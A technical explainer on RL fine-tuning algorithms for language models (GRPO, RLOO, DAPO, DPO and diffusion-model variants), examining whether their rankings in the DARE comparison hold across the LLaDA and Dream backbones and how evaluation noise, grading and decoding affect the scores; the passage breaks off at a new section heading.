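# Whether rankings of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning algorithms hold across backbone models and implementations

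## What is compared when fine-tuning algorithms are ranked

Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning trains a language model further on its own outputs. The model writes answers to a question, a program or a second model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result. Researchers have proposed dozens of these algorithms, and most of their papers include a table in which the new algorithm outperforms older ones. These comparisons usually use one or a few starting models and one set of code and settings, so the order might change with a different model or different code.

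Rankings of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning algorithms do not always hold when the starting model, called the backbone model or backbone, changes. The backbone may come straight from pretraining on raw text, or it may already follow instructions. In *DARE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran two algorithms, Coupled-GRPO and d1, in the same code on two backbones, LLaDA and Dream. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Coupled-GRPO beat d1 by 85.3% to 83.7% on LLaDA but lost to it by 80.3% to 82.5% on Dream. This is called a rank reversal.

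### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as a few hundred math questions. The model samples several answers to each prompt. Each answer is called a rollout, and the rollouts for the same prompt form a group. Group sizes differ a lot between papers. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) uses groups of 64, while *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) uses groups of 16.

Each rollout then gets a reward. For a math question, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Where no such check exists, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer.

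A reward of 1 is hard to interpret alone, since the model may nearly always get that question right. So the algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt, and the difference is called the advantage. The update should make a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines how strongly.

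Finally, the training code updates the model. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in every rollout, it computes the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that token more probable. It multiplies this direction by the advantage, averages over the batch and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. After one or several such steps, it discards the rollouts and generates new ones with the updated model.

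Generating rollouts takes more compute than updating the model. Wolfe's *GRPO++* reports that generation took 5 to 14 times as much compute as the updates for the open model Olmo 3. Most training systems therefore use a separate, faster program, called the rollout engine, for generation and another program for the updates.

### PPO, RLOO and GRPO

PPO (proximal policy optimization) dates from 2017 and was for some time the default reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models. Its baseline comes from a value model, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained and takes up memory and compute. It also has to be accurate at every token, although the reward normally arrives only at the end.

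PPO also limits the update, using a method called clipping. After the first update on a batch, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the rollouts. PPO therefore computes, for each token, the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. Once updates have moved this ratio more than a set distance from 1 in the desired direction, the token no longer contributes to the gradient. With the usual distance of 0.2, a token that started at probability 0.01 gets no further upward push after it reaches 0.012.

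REINFORCE is older and plainer. It multiplies the gradient of a rollout's log-probability by reward minus baseline, with no value model and no clipping. Any baseline that does not depend on the rollout itself leaves the average update unchanged and can make it less noisy. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues' *Back to Basics* (2024) took up for language models, uses the other rollouts in the group. With $k$ rollouts and rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

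$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j .$$

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps PPO's clipping and replaces the value model with group statistics. It maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_i\frac1{L_i}\sum_t\big(m_{i,t}-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)\Big],\qquad m_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)$$

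with

$$r_{i,t}=\frac{P_{i,t}}{P^{\text{old}}_{i,t}},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

The symbols are:

- $\theta$: the weights of the model in training.
- $\mathbb{E}$: the average over prompts and over the groups of rollouts sampled for them.
- $G$: the group size, and $L_i$ the length of the $i$-th rollout in tokens. The sums run over the rollouts $i$ of the group and the tokens $t$ of each rollout.
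- $P_{i,t}$: the probability that the model in training gives to token $t$ of rollout $i$, given the prompt and the tokens before it. $P^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model gave the same token when it wrote the rollout.
- $r_{i,t}$: the probability ratio from PPO, $\varepsilon$ the clipping bound, and $m_{i,t}$ what the token contributes after clipping.
- $R_i$: the reward of rollout $i$, and $\hat A_i$ its advantage, the same for all its tokens.
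- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$: a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, with weight $\beta$. Many later papers set $\beta$ to zero.

If only the first of four rollouts in a group is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, while RLOO gives them 1 and −0.33. The signs necessarily agree, and the proportions within the group are also the same, but the two algorithms weight this group differently relative to other groups.

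According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), GRPO without clipping is, for large groups, RLOO applied to a transformed reward, $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the prompt. The slope of that function, $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, determines how much weight each prompt gets, so a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets about 2.3 times the weight of one that it solves half the time. Whether the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts helps presumably depends on how many such prompts the backbone faces.

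### The variants, and learning from pairs

Most newer entries in the tables are edits to the GRPO formula:

- Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues' *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removes the division by $L_i$ and the division by the standard deviation. Its advantage is then RLOO's up to the constant factor $G/(G-1)$, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows in a few lines of algebra.
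- *DAPO* raises the upper clipping bound, replaces prompts whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, averages the loss over all tokens in the group at once, and grades the penalty for overlong answers.
- GSPO computes one probability ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips whole responses. It comes from Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*.
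- CISPO, which the company MiniMax proposed in *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and still used in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), caps the ratio and treats it as a fixed weight, so that a token beyond the bound still contributes to the update.

The last two edits make no difference when each batch is used for only one update. At the first update on a batch, every ratio equals 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradients that Zheng and colleagues derive for GSPO and GRPO coincide. With a single update, any measured gap between the two algorithms would therefore be noise, whatever the backbone. *DeepSeekMath* used one update per round of sampling, whereas *MiniMax-M1* used 16 rounds of updates.

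DPO (direct preference optimization) and SimPO work differently. They are preference methods: they learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a better one $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, which somebody has usually collected before training starts. Write $\ell(y)$ for the log-probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the one that a frozen reference model gives. The two losses that Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, sets out are then

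$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\beta\big[\ell(y_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{\ell(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\ell(y_l)}{|y_l|}\Big]-\gamma\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $|y|$ the length of an answer in tokens and $\beta$ the strength of the preference signal. DPO raises the better answer's probability relative to the worse one's, both measured against the reference model. SimPO drops the reference model, divides by answer length and asks for a margin $\gamma$ between the two answers.

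Neither method needs rollouts during training, so both take little compute, but the pairs grow stale as the model changes. *DeepSeekMath* tests the effect of staleness cleanly, though on a simpler method than DPO, fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. It compares training on answers from the initial model with training on answers from the current model. Results were similar early in training, but later the current model's answers gave clearly better results.

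### What else goes into a score

A reported score depends on the algorithm, backbone model, training data, reward, hyper-parameters (settings the researcher picks, such as the learning rate), training code, rollout engine, test-time decoding settings, grader and random seed. Several of the other factors can change the score more than switching algorithms typically does.

A model's score can depend heavily on the grader. Li tested a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K before reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. It scored 62.9% with a grader that searches the text flexibly for the answer and 10.69% with one that requires a specific format. Under the strict grader, an algorithm that taught the model only the format could appear to greatly improve its mathematical ability.

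The effect of the training questions depends on the prompt template. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports runs of one algorithm on one backbone with different templates and question sets. With one template, the model's performance levelled off lower when the question set was narrow. With another, training on GSM8K gave the best final result, even though its questions are far easier than those in the test.

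Code and engines cause less visible problems. Liu and colleagues' paper also lists five popular open-source implementations of PPO, all of which divide the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not. MiniMax's engineers found that their rollout engine and training program gave different probabilities to the same tokens, even with identical weights. In *MiniMax-M1*, this training-rollout mismatch stopped the reward from growing until they raised the numerical precision of the output layer. They also warn that the default optimizer settings in a widely used training library can keep training from converging.

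Decoding settings are the rules for sampling answers at test time. *DAPO* samples 32 answers per problem with some randomness and averages the results. Li uses a single answer, formed by always choosing the most likely token. Results can also vary with the seed, the number that starts a run's random choices. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a GRPO configuration on a 1-billion-parameter model where the final results from two seeds differed by a factor of seven. In another setup in that paper, Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO by 0.3 percentage points on one seed and 1.8 on the other, margins about as large as the difference between seeds.

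The same name can refer to different algorithms. What Li calls CISPO is a sentence-level variant of GRPO with per-token clipping, which differs from MiniMax's formula, and it failed badly in Li's runs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues that found CISPO had the best long-run performance of recent algorithms. The large apparent rank reversal between these two results is at least partly due to the difference in definitions.

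A ranking assembled from several papers is very hard to interpret. Suppose paper A reports a score of 50 for one algorithm and paper B reports 47 for another. The 3-point gap combines the effect of the algorithm with the effects of every other difference between the papers, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate them.

DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO and reported 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Yu and colleagues started from the same backbone, but their first GRPO run reached only 30%. Their finished algorithm, DAPO, reached 50%. DAPO's lead over GRPO is therefore 20 points when measured against their own GRPO run but 3 points when measured against DeepSeek's, because the two GRPO runs differ by 17 points. Yu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek left important training details out of its report.

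A shared implementation, in which all the algorithms use the same rollout, reward, training and evaluation code, removes most of the confusion described above. Yang and colleagues and Li each built one, and both said they did so because comparisons between papers are unreliable. A shared implementation cannot show that the algorithm that ranks first on one backbone would also rank first on another. Testing that requires repeating the whole comparison on the other backbone.

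Hyper-parameters are hard to choose fairly even within a shared implementation. The simple policy is to give every algorithm the same values, but the same value can have different effects in different algorithms. Zheng and colleagues clip GRPO at 0.2 and 0.27 and GSPO at 0.0003 and 0.0004, because GSPO's ratio is averaged over a whole response and varies far less than GRPO's single-token ratio. A shared bound of 0.2 would almost entirely disable GSPO's clipping. The alternative is to tune each algorithm separately, which takes many more runs and favors whichever algorithm is tuned most.

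### Measuring agreement and noise

To compare two rankings one needs a number for how well they agree. Kendall's tau is the usual choice. Take every pair of algorithms and check whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant pair). Without ties,

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}} .$$

Kendall's $\tau$ runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones. Suppose four algorithms rank A, B, C, D on one backbone and B, A, D, C on another. Of the six pairs, two (A and B, C and D) swap and four keep their order, so $\tau=(4-2)/6=0.33$. If instead A falls from first to last and the rest stay in order, three pairs swap and $\tau$ is 0.

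Tau can be high by chance when so few algorithms are ranked. Four algorithms can be ordered in 24 ways, and 4 of those orders give a tau of 0.67 or more with any given ranking, so two unrelated rankings would agree that well one time in six. Tau also ignores the size of the gaps between algorithms, so a reversed pair lowers tau by the same amount whether the two algorithms are 0.1 or 20 points apart.

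That is why the second tool matters, the standard error of an accuracy. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ problems correctly, and the problems are a random draw from all the problems of that kind, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

For $p=0.5$ and the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30}=0.091$, or 9.1 percentage points. The table gives the same calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and for the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The last column gives the standard error of the gap between two such scores, which is $\sqrt2$ times that of a single score if the two are independent.

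| Benchmark | Problems | Standard error at 50% | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one year) | 30 | 9.1 points | 12.9 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |

A common rule of thumb is to take a gap seriously only if it is at least about twice its standard error, which is about 26 points on AIME, 11 on HumanEval and 4 on GSM8K. This is somewhat too strict when two models answer the same problems, because hard problems tend to lower both scores, so part of the chance variation cancels. Sampling 32 answers per problem also reduces the noise, but not the part that comes from which 30 problems AIME set. The formula covers only variation from the test problems and omits variation between training runs with different seeds, which can be larger.

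By this formula, the reversal between Coupled-GRPO and d1 is suggestive but falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap is 1.6 points on LLaDA, about 1.1 standard errors, and 2.2 points in the opposite direction on Dream, about 1.5 standard errors. The shift between the two gaps is 3.8 points, or 1.8 standard errors.

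## One implementation on two backbone models

The reversal between Coupled-GRPO and d1 on GSM8K comes from a larger comparison. In April 2026 Yang and colleagues released DARE, a codebase for training and testing diffusion language models, and used it to compare RL algorithms on LLaDA and Dream. Most of these algorithms had existed only in their own papers' code. DARE implements them on top of verl, an open-source library for RL fine-tuning, and scores the trained models with the evaluation toolkit OpenCompass. The algorithms differ mainly in their loss and in how they estimate the probability of an answer, an estimate that ordinary language models don't need.

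### Why diffusion models lack an exact answer probability

An ordinary language model generates text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts from an answer made entirely of placeholders, called mask tokens, and fills it in over many steps. At each step the network predicts a token for every placeholder. The decoder keeps the predictions with the highest probability and turns the rest back into placeholders, so the end of a sentence can appear before its middle.

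GRPO needs the probability of each rollout before and after an update, and DPO needs the probabilities of two competing answers. With a left-to-right model this is easy, because the log-probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $q$ is a sum over its tokens, and one pass through the network gives every term:

$$\log\pi(y\mid q)=\sum_k\log\pi(y_k\mid q,y_{<k}).$$

A diffusion model can arrive at the same answer by many routes. Raajesh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models*, write its probability as a sum over all of them,

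$$\pi(y\mid q)=\sum_{z\to y}\pi(z\mid q),$$

where each $z$ is a trajectory, a series of partly filled answers that ends in $y$. Four tokens that appear one at a time already have 24 possible orders. For an answer of several hundred tokens, nobody can compute the sum.

Suppose a decoder reveals the two-word answer "blue sky" one word at a time, in random order. If "blue" is revealed first, the network might give it a probability of 0.5 and then give "sky" 0.8, so the probability of producing the answer is 0.40. If "sky" is revealed first, the network might give it 0.3 and then give "blue" 0.9, which makes the probability 0.27. Each order comes up half the time, so the answer's overall probability is the average, 0.335.

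The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

$$B(y\mid q)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p(y_i\mid y_t,q)\Big]\le\log\pi(y\mid q).$$

To compute the bound, one draws a masking rate $t$ between 0 and 1, hides each token of the finished answer with probability $t$ to get a partly masked copy $y_t$, and has the network restore the hidden tokens. One then adds up their log-probabilities, divides by $t$ and averages over many draws. For "blue sky" the bound is −1.11, which corresponds to a probability of 0.329, just under the true 0.335.

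The average is exact only over infinitely many draws. Training code uses a handful, called Monte Carlo samples, and their values vary widely. If $t$ is 0.1 and only "sky" is hidden, the draw's value is $10\times\ln 0.8=-2.2$. If nothing is hidden, its value is 0. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes the considerable computation used to reduce this noise.

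The bound has a second weakness, which more draws cannot fix. It describes a model that reveals tokens at random, whereas real decoders pick the positions where the network is most confident. *GDSD* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a form of training-rollout mismatch.

### Six substitutes

The substitute used in d1 needs the least compute. It hides the whole answer along with a random part of the prompt, and takes every token's probability from a single pass. In the example this gives $0.5\times0.3=0.15$ instead of 0.335, because the estimate ignores that each word makes the other more likely. Yang and colleagues class both this method and the similar Coupled-GRPO as special cases of the ELBO, with one Monte Carlo sample for d1 and two for Coupled-GRPO.

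CJ-GRPO trains on the steps the decoder actually took. In *Taming Masked Diffusion Language Models via Consistency Trajectory Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) store the partly filled answer at every step, together with the positions filled next, and apply a GRPO-style loss to each step. Memory use grows with the number of steps. In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) present a related method that saves some of this memory by updating only on selected steps. CJ-GRPO takes the choice of which positions to fill as given. Raajesh and colleagues argue that this choice is also part of the model's behavior, and they construct a small example in which training on token probabilities alone misses an available improvement.

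VRPO is a preference method from *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with ELBO estimates. To reduce the noise in these estimates, it uses eight samples for each, draws a new masking rate for each sample, and masks the same tokens for the model being trained and the reference model, so that much of the error cancels when their estimates are subtracted.

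Raising a lower bound on the probability of a good answer pushes the true probability up, but lowering that bound for a bad answer may leave the true probability unchanged. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) therefore raises the lower bound for rollouts with positive advantage and lowers an upper bound for those with negative advantage. In practice, it mixes the two bounds for the negative rollouts because the upper bound alone is noisy. It also hides tokens block by block, to imitate a decoder that finishes one block of text before starting the next.

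BGPO deals with memory. Its starting point is a PPO-style objective in which the advantage $A$ of a rollout is multiplied by the ratio of its new to its old probability. With ELBO estimates in place of log-probabilities, the objective for one rollout is

$$\exp\Big(\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n d_j\Big)A,$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the new and the old model on the $j$-th masked copy. The exponential ties all $n$ copies together, so the training code has to keep all of them in memory to compute the gradient. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models*, could fit only four copies for math and two for code. They replace the expression with a sum that never exceeds it:

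$$\frac1n\sum_j(1+d_j)A\ \ \text{if }A\ge0,\qquad \frac1n\sum_j e^{d_j}A\ \ \text{if }A<0.$$

Each copy now contributes its own term, so the code can process one copy at a time. At the first update on a batch, every $d_j$ is zero, so the two expressions have the same value and gradient. Lin and colleagues use the memory this saves for 16 samples, or 32 on Sudoku.

### The runs and their scores

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-7B-Instruct. According to Lin and colleagues, LLaDA is a diffusion model trained from scratch, while Dream was adapted from a left-to-right model. All algorithms used groups of eight rollouts, text blocks of 32 tokens and no KL penalty. Those that rely on Monte Carlo estimates used 16 samples.

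For math, the models trained on the combined training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Answers could be up to 512 tokens long, generated over 256 decoding steps. For code, the models trained on 16,000 programming problems of medium difficulty and were tested on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. The planning tasks were Countdown, where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic on given numbers, and Sudoku, with answers of up to 256 tokens over 128 steps. Math and planning runs made one pass through the training questions. Yang and colleagues report planning scores only for LLaDA, and no VRPO scores for Dream.

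| Algorithm | GSM8K, LLaDA | GSM8K, Dream | MATH, LLaDA | MATH, Dream | HumanEval, LLaDA | HumanEval, Dream | MBPP, LLaDA | MBPP, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.5 | 77.2 | 34.6 | 39.6 | 46.9 | 57.9 | 37.9 | 56.2 |
| d1 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 40.6 | 49.7 | 47.6 | 60.7 | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 85.3 | 80.3 | 41.0 | 40.4 | 45.1 | 61.6 | 38.1 | 60.3 |
| CJ-GRPO | 85.6 | 85.7 | 39.2 | 50.7 | 45.1 | 58.5 | 40.9 | 57.5 |
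| SPG | 83.5 | 59.4 | 40.6 | 25.2 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| BGPO | 82.3 | 83.9 | 40.0 | 48.9 | 45.1 | 56.7 | 40.3 | 58.7 |
| VRPO | 81.9 | – | 35.8 | – | 52.4 | – | 42.8 | – |

SPG has the most striking results. On LLaDA, it is competitive in math and the best of the five shared algorithms on both code tests. On Dream, it ranks last on every test and always scores below the untrained model, by 40 points on HumanEval.

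CJ-GRPO is the only algorithm that leads the same test on both backbones, and it does so on GSM8K. The DARE team also developed CJ-GRPO, with the same lead author. Researchers tend to know best how to set up their own algorithms, so this lead deserves a little extra caution.

### How far the two rankings agree

Five algorithms were run on both backbones. On GSM8K, their ranking from best to worst is CJ-GRPO, Coupled-GRPO, d1, SPG, BGPO on LLaDA, and CJ-GRPO, BGPO, d1, Coupled-GRPO, SPG on Dream. Of the ten pairs of algorithms, the four that include CJ-GRPO keep their order, as do Coupled-GRPO over SPG and d1 over SPG. The other four reverse, so Kendall's $\tau=(6-4)/10=0.2$.

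On MATH, the rankings on the two models look closer to opposites. CJ-GRPO goes from last on LLaDA to first on Dream, and Coupled-GRPO goes from first to fourth. The rank correlations on the code tests are also negative. Ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement.

| Test | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Ties | Tau | Tau without SPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
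| MATH | 2 | 7 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| HumanEval | 2 | 5 | 3 | −0.3 | 0.17 |
| MBPP | 2 | 8 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.33 |

SPG's failure on Dream explains only part of this. Without SPG, agreement becomes slightly positive on HumanEval but gets worse on GSM8K and MATH.

The LLaDA ranking alone would have been little help in choosing an algorithm for Dream, but these results don't establish that changing the backbone reverses the ranking. Five algorithms can be ordered in 120 ways, and two unrelated rankings would have a tau of 0.2 or more about 41% of the time and −0.6 or lower about 12% of the time. Only a tau of 0.8 or more would be good evidence of agreement at the usual 5% level, and none of the four tests has a tau close to that.

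Yang and colleagues trained on the GSM8K and MATH question sets together, so presumably the same trained models produced both columns. On Dream, the rankings from the two tests agree well, with a tau of 0.8. On LLaDA they are nearly unrelated, with a tau of 0.1, even though the backbone is the same for both tests. Much of LLaDA's ranking is therefore probably noise, which also affects any comparison with Dream's ranking.

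### Which gaps are larger than chance

On HumanEval, a gap between two scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The five shared algorithms span 3.7 points on LLaDA, or six problems, and the four algorithms other than SPG span 4.9 points on Dream, so neither ranking means much. SPG's fall to 17.7 on Dream is too large to attribute to noise, since it is more than eight standard errors below the untrained model.

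LLaDA's MATH scores span 1.8 points, which is less than two standard errors whether the test had 500 problems, as in the common short version, or the full 5,000. CJ-GRPO moves from last place on LLaDA to first on Dream, but its last place could easily be chance. Its 10.3-point lead over Coupled-GRPO on Dream would be about three standard errors with 500 problems. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the size of the gap depends on the backbone, but only weak evidence that its direction does. On MBPP, with the usual 500 test problems, no gap on either backbone reaches two standard errors.

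GSM8K is the most informative test, and its best-supported reversal is between Coupled-GRPO and BGPO. Coupled-GRPO leads by 3.0 points (2.1 standard errors) on LLaDA and trails by 3.6 points (2.4 standard errors) on Dream, a total swing of 6.6 points (3.2 standard errors). These figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because this is the strongest reversal among ten pairs. If five algorithms were equally good, the largest of their ten gaps would still exceed two standard errors about a quarter of the time.

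These figures account only for chance in which problems the test includes. Yang and colleagues give one score per algorithm, backbone and test, with no seeds, repeated runs or error bars. A second Coupled-GRPO run on Dream might score 80 again or 84, and we can't tell which from the study. The problem is worst for the runs that collapsed, since an unlucky seed can be enough to make an unstable run collapse.

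### Changing the task on one backbone

The planning results have the largest gaps in the study, and there the backbone is LLaDA throughout.

| Algorithm | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16.8 | 26.2 |
| d1 | 10.7 | 31.8 |
| Coupled-GRPO | 77.9 | 21.3 |
| CJ-GRPO | 65.2 | 25.0 |
| SPG | 10.1 | 27.9 |
| BGPO | 10.0 | 42.6 |
| VRPO | 21.5 | 29.0 |

Coupled-GRPO comes first on Countdown and last on Sudoku, and BGPO does the opposite. Among the five algorithms that also ran on Dream, nine of the ten pairs swap order, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.8. That figure is less precise than it looks because three of the scores are nearly identical, at around 10, but the main contrast is larger than sampling error could explain. Even with only 100 test problems, the 68-point gap on Countdown would be more than ten standard errors, and the 21-point gap on Sudoku more than three.

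So changing the task reorders the algorithms at least as much as changing the backbone does. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that no algorithm dominates across tasks. Part of the contrast may come from failed runs. Three of the five algorithms finished Countdown below the untrained model, which looks more like failed training than a poor fit between algorithm and task.

### Untrained models with better decoding

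Yang and colleagues also evaluated the untrained models separately, choosing the answer length, block length and number of decoding steps for each model and benchmark. These scores often differ from the untrained scores in the algorithm comparison.

| Backbone and test | Untrained, decoding tuned | Untrained, in the comparison | Best of the five shared algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 79.68 | 76.5 | 85.6 |
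| LLaDA, MATH | 41.08 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| LLaDA, HumanEval | 46.34 | 46.9 | 48.8 |
| LLaDA, MBPP | 38.80 | 37.9 | 41.9 |
| Dream, GSM8K | 83.24 | 77.2 | 85.7 |
| Dream, MATH | 48.02 | 39.6 | 50.7 |
| Dream, HumanEval | 78.05 | 57.9 | 61.6 |
| Dream, MBPP | 56.40 | 56.2 | 60.3 |

On MATH, the best algorithm raised LLaDA's score from 34.6 to 41.0, while the untrained model with tuned decoding scored 41.08. On HumanEval, the untrained Dream model beat every trained version by more than 16 points. The training may still be useful, because the trained models might also have gained from tuned decoding. But changing the decoding setup often affects scores more than changing the algorithm does, and one fixed setup may suit some trained models better than others.

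The two evaluations may also have used different versions of MATH. Each problem on a 500-problem test is worth 0.2 points, so a single pass could produce every LLaDA score in the algorithm comparison, but not a score of 41.08. Dream's scores in that comparison fit a 500-problem test for the untrained model, Coupled-GRPO and SPG (39.6, 40.4 and 25.2), but not for d1, CJ-GRPO and BGPO (49.7, 50.7 and 48.9). The last three scores are close to the 48.02 from the tuned evaluation.

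This could be a coincidence or the result of averaging several passes. But if the two groups did go through different evaluations, most of the apparent lead over Coupled-GRPO on MATH would not come from training. d1's 60.7 on HumanEval is similarly odd, since solving 99 of the 164 problems gives 60.4 and solving 100 gives 61.0.

### Scores that match other papers

The VRPO column in the DARE comparison needs a separate warning because all six of its scores are identical to scores reported elsewhere for LLaDA 1.5. Zhu and colleagues had already produced and released that model by training LLaDA with VRPO on 350,000 preference pairs that they collected internally. Wang and colleagues later tested it as a baseline for SPG and, with answers of 512 tokens, reported the same 81.9 on GSM8K, 35.8 on MATH, 21.5 on Countdown and 29.0 on Sudoku. The other two scores, 52.4 on HumanEval and 42.8 on MBPP,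 match those that Zhu and colleagues published.

Six matches to the decimal are very unlikely by chance, so the column almost certainly collects published results for an existing model rather than results from a VRPO run in the shared code. That undermines VRPO's first place on both code tests. Zhu and colleagues picked the best decoding strategy for each task. When Wang and colleagues tested the same model on code at the same answer length as before, it scored only 32.3 on HumanEval and 40.1 on MBPP. The rank correlations are unaffected because they leave VRPO out.

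The untrained LLaDA scores on MATH, Countdown and Sudoku (34.6, 16.8 and 26.2) also match those of Wang and colleagues, so the gains over the untrained model on these three tests may be differences between scores from two evaluation setups. The order of the trained models does not depend on the untrained scores.

### Why some runs collapsed

Yang and colleagues published reward curves for several runs, and those for d1, Coupled-GRPO and CJ-GRPO were usually steady. BGPO's reward collapsed late in the math run on LLaDA. On Countdown, d1, SPG and BGPO became unstable and then got much worse. SPG was also unstable on Dream in both math and code.

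They attribute this to estimator noise. SPG and BGPO depend on Monte Carlo estimates of the ELBO, which vary a lot when there are too few samples, and this noise carries into the updates. Experiments elsewhere give this explanation some support. When Zhu and colleagues increased the number of samples in VRPO from one to eight, the variance of their preference score fell from 44.0 to 1.0 and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.1% to 83.3%. Lin and colleagues raised BGPO's sample count from 1 to 16, and its score on the 500-problem version of MATH rose from 43.5 to 45.7.

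Several other results do not fit well with noise as the explanation for the collapses. In DARE, SPG and BGPO used 16 samples each but were less stable than d1 and Coupled-GRPO, which used the equivalent of one and two. Lin and colleagues measured the gradients directly and found both large noise and large bias in the estimate that d1 uses. If noise alone caused collapses, d1 should have been among the least stable algorithms everywhere, but it collapsed only on Countdown.

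A large increase in noise can also do little harm. In another experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the model and its reference no longer shared the same hidden tokens. The variance of the preference score rose about a thousandfold, from 2.2 to 2,183.7, but accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. VRPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, which may make it less sensitive to noise than training on fresh rollouts.

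Tang and colleagues emphasize bias rather than noise. If the ELBO gives the wrong probability for the decoder producing an answer, the ratio between the new and old models is systematically wrong, and extra samples only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Their method, GDSD, does not use the ratio. It had steadier reward curves than earlier ELBO-based methods and beat them by up to 19.6 points on planning tasks with Dream. These results fit their explanation, but GDSD changes the whole loss, so the gain could have other causes. Yang and colleagues did not vary the number of samples. A direct test of the noise explanation would repeat the collapsed runs with, say, 4, 16 and 64 samples and several seeds each.

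SPG's failure on Dream may also have a simpler cause. SPG lowered Dream's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 17.7 but its MBPP score only from 56.2 to 54.4. A model that had lost its ability to program should have done badly on both tests, so it is at least as plausible that the format of its answers changed.

Yang and colleagues also leave unclear which version of each model they tested. BGPO's reward collapsed late in the math run on LLaDA, yet its scores there are well above the untrained model's, which suggests that they came from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made before the collapse. Lin and colleagues tested their models every 20 steps and reported the best checkpoint. Yang and colleagues describe no rule for choosing a checkpoint, and for an unstable algorithm the choice between the best and the last could decide its rank.

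Estimator noise is an especially doubtful explanation for BGPO's score of 10.0 on Countdown, because Lin and colleagues reached 87.5 with BGPO using the same backbone, library, group size and number of samples.

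## The same algorithms in their original papers

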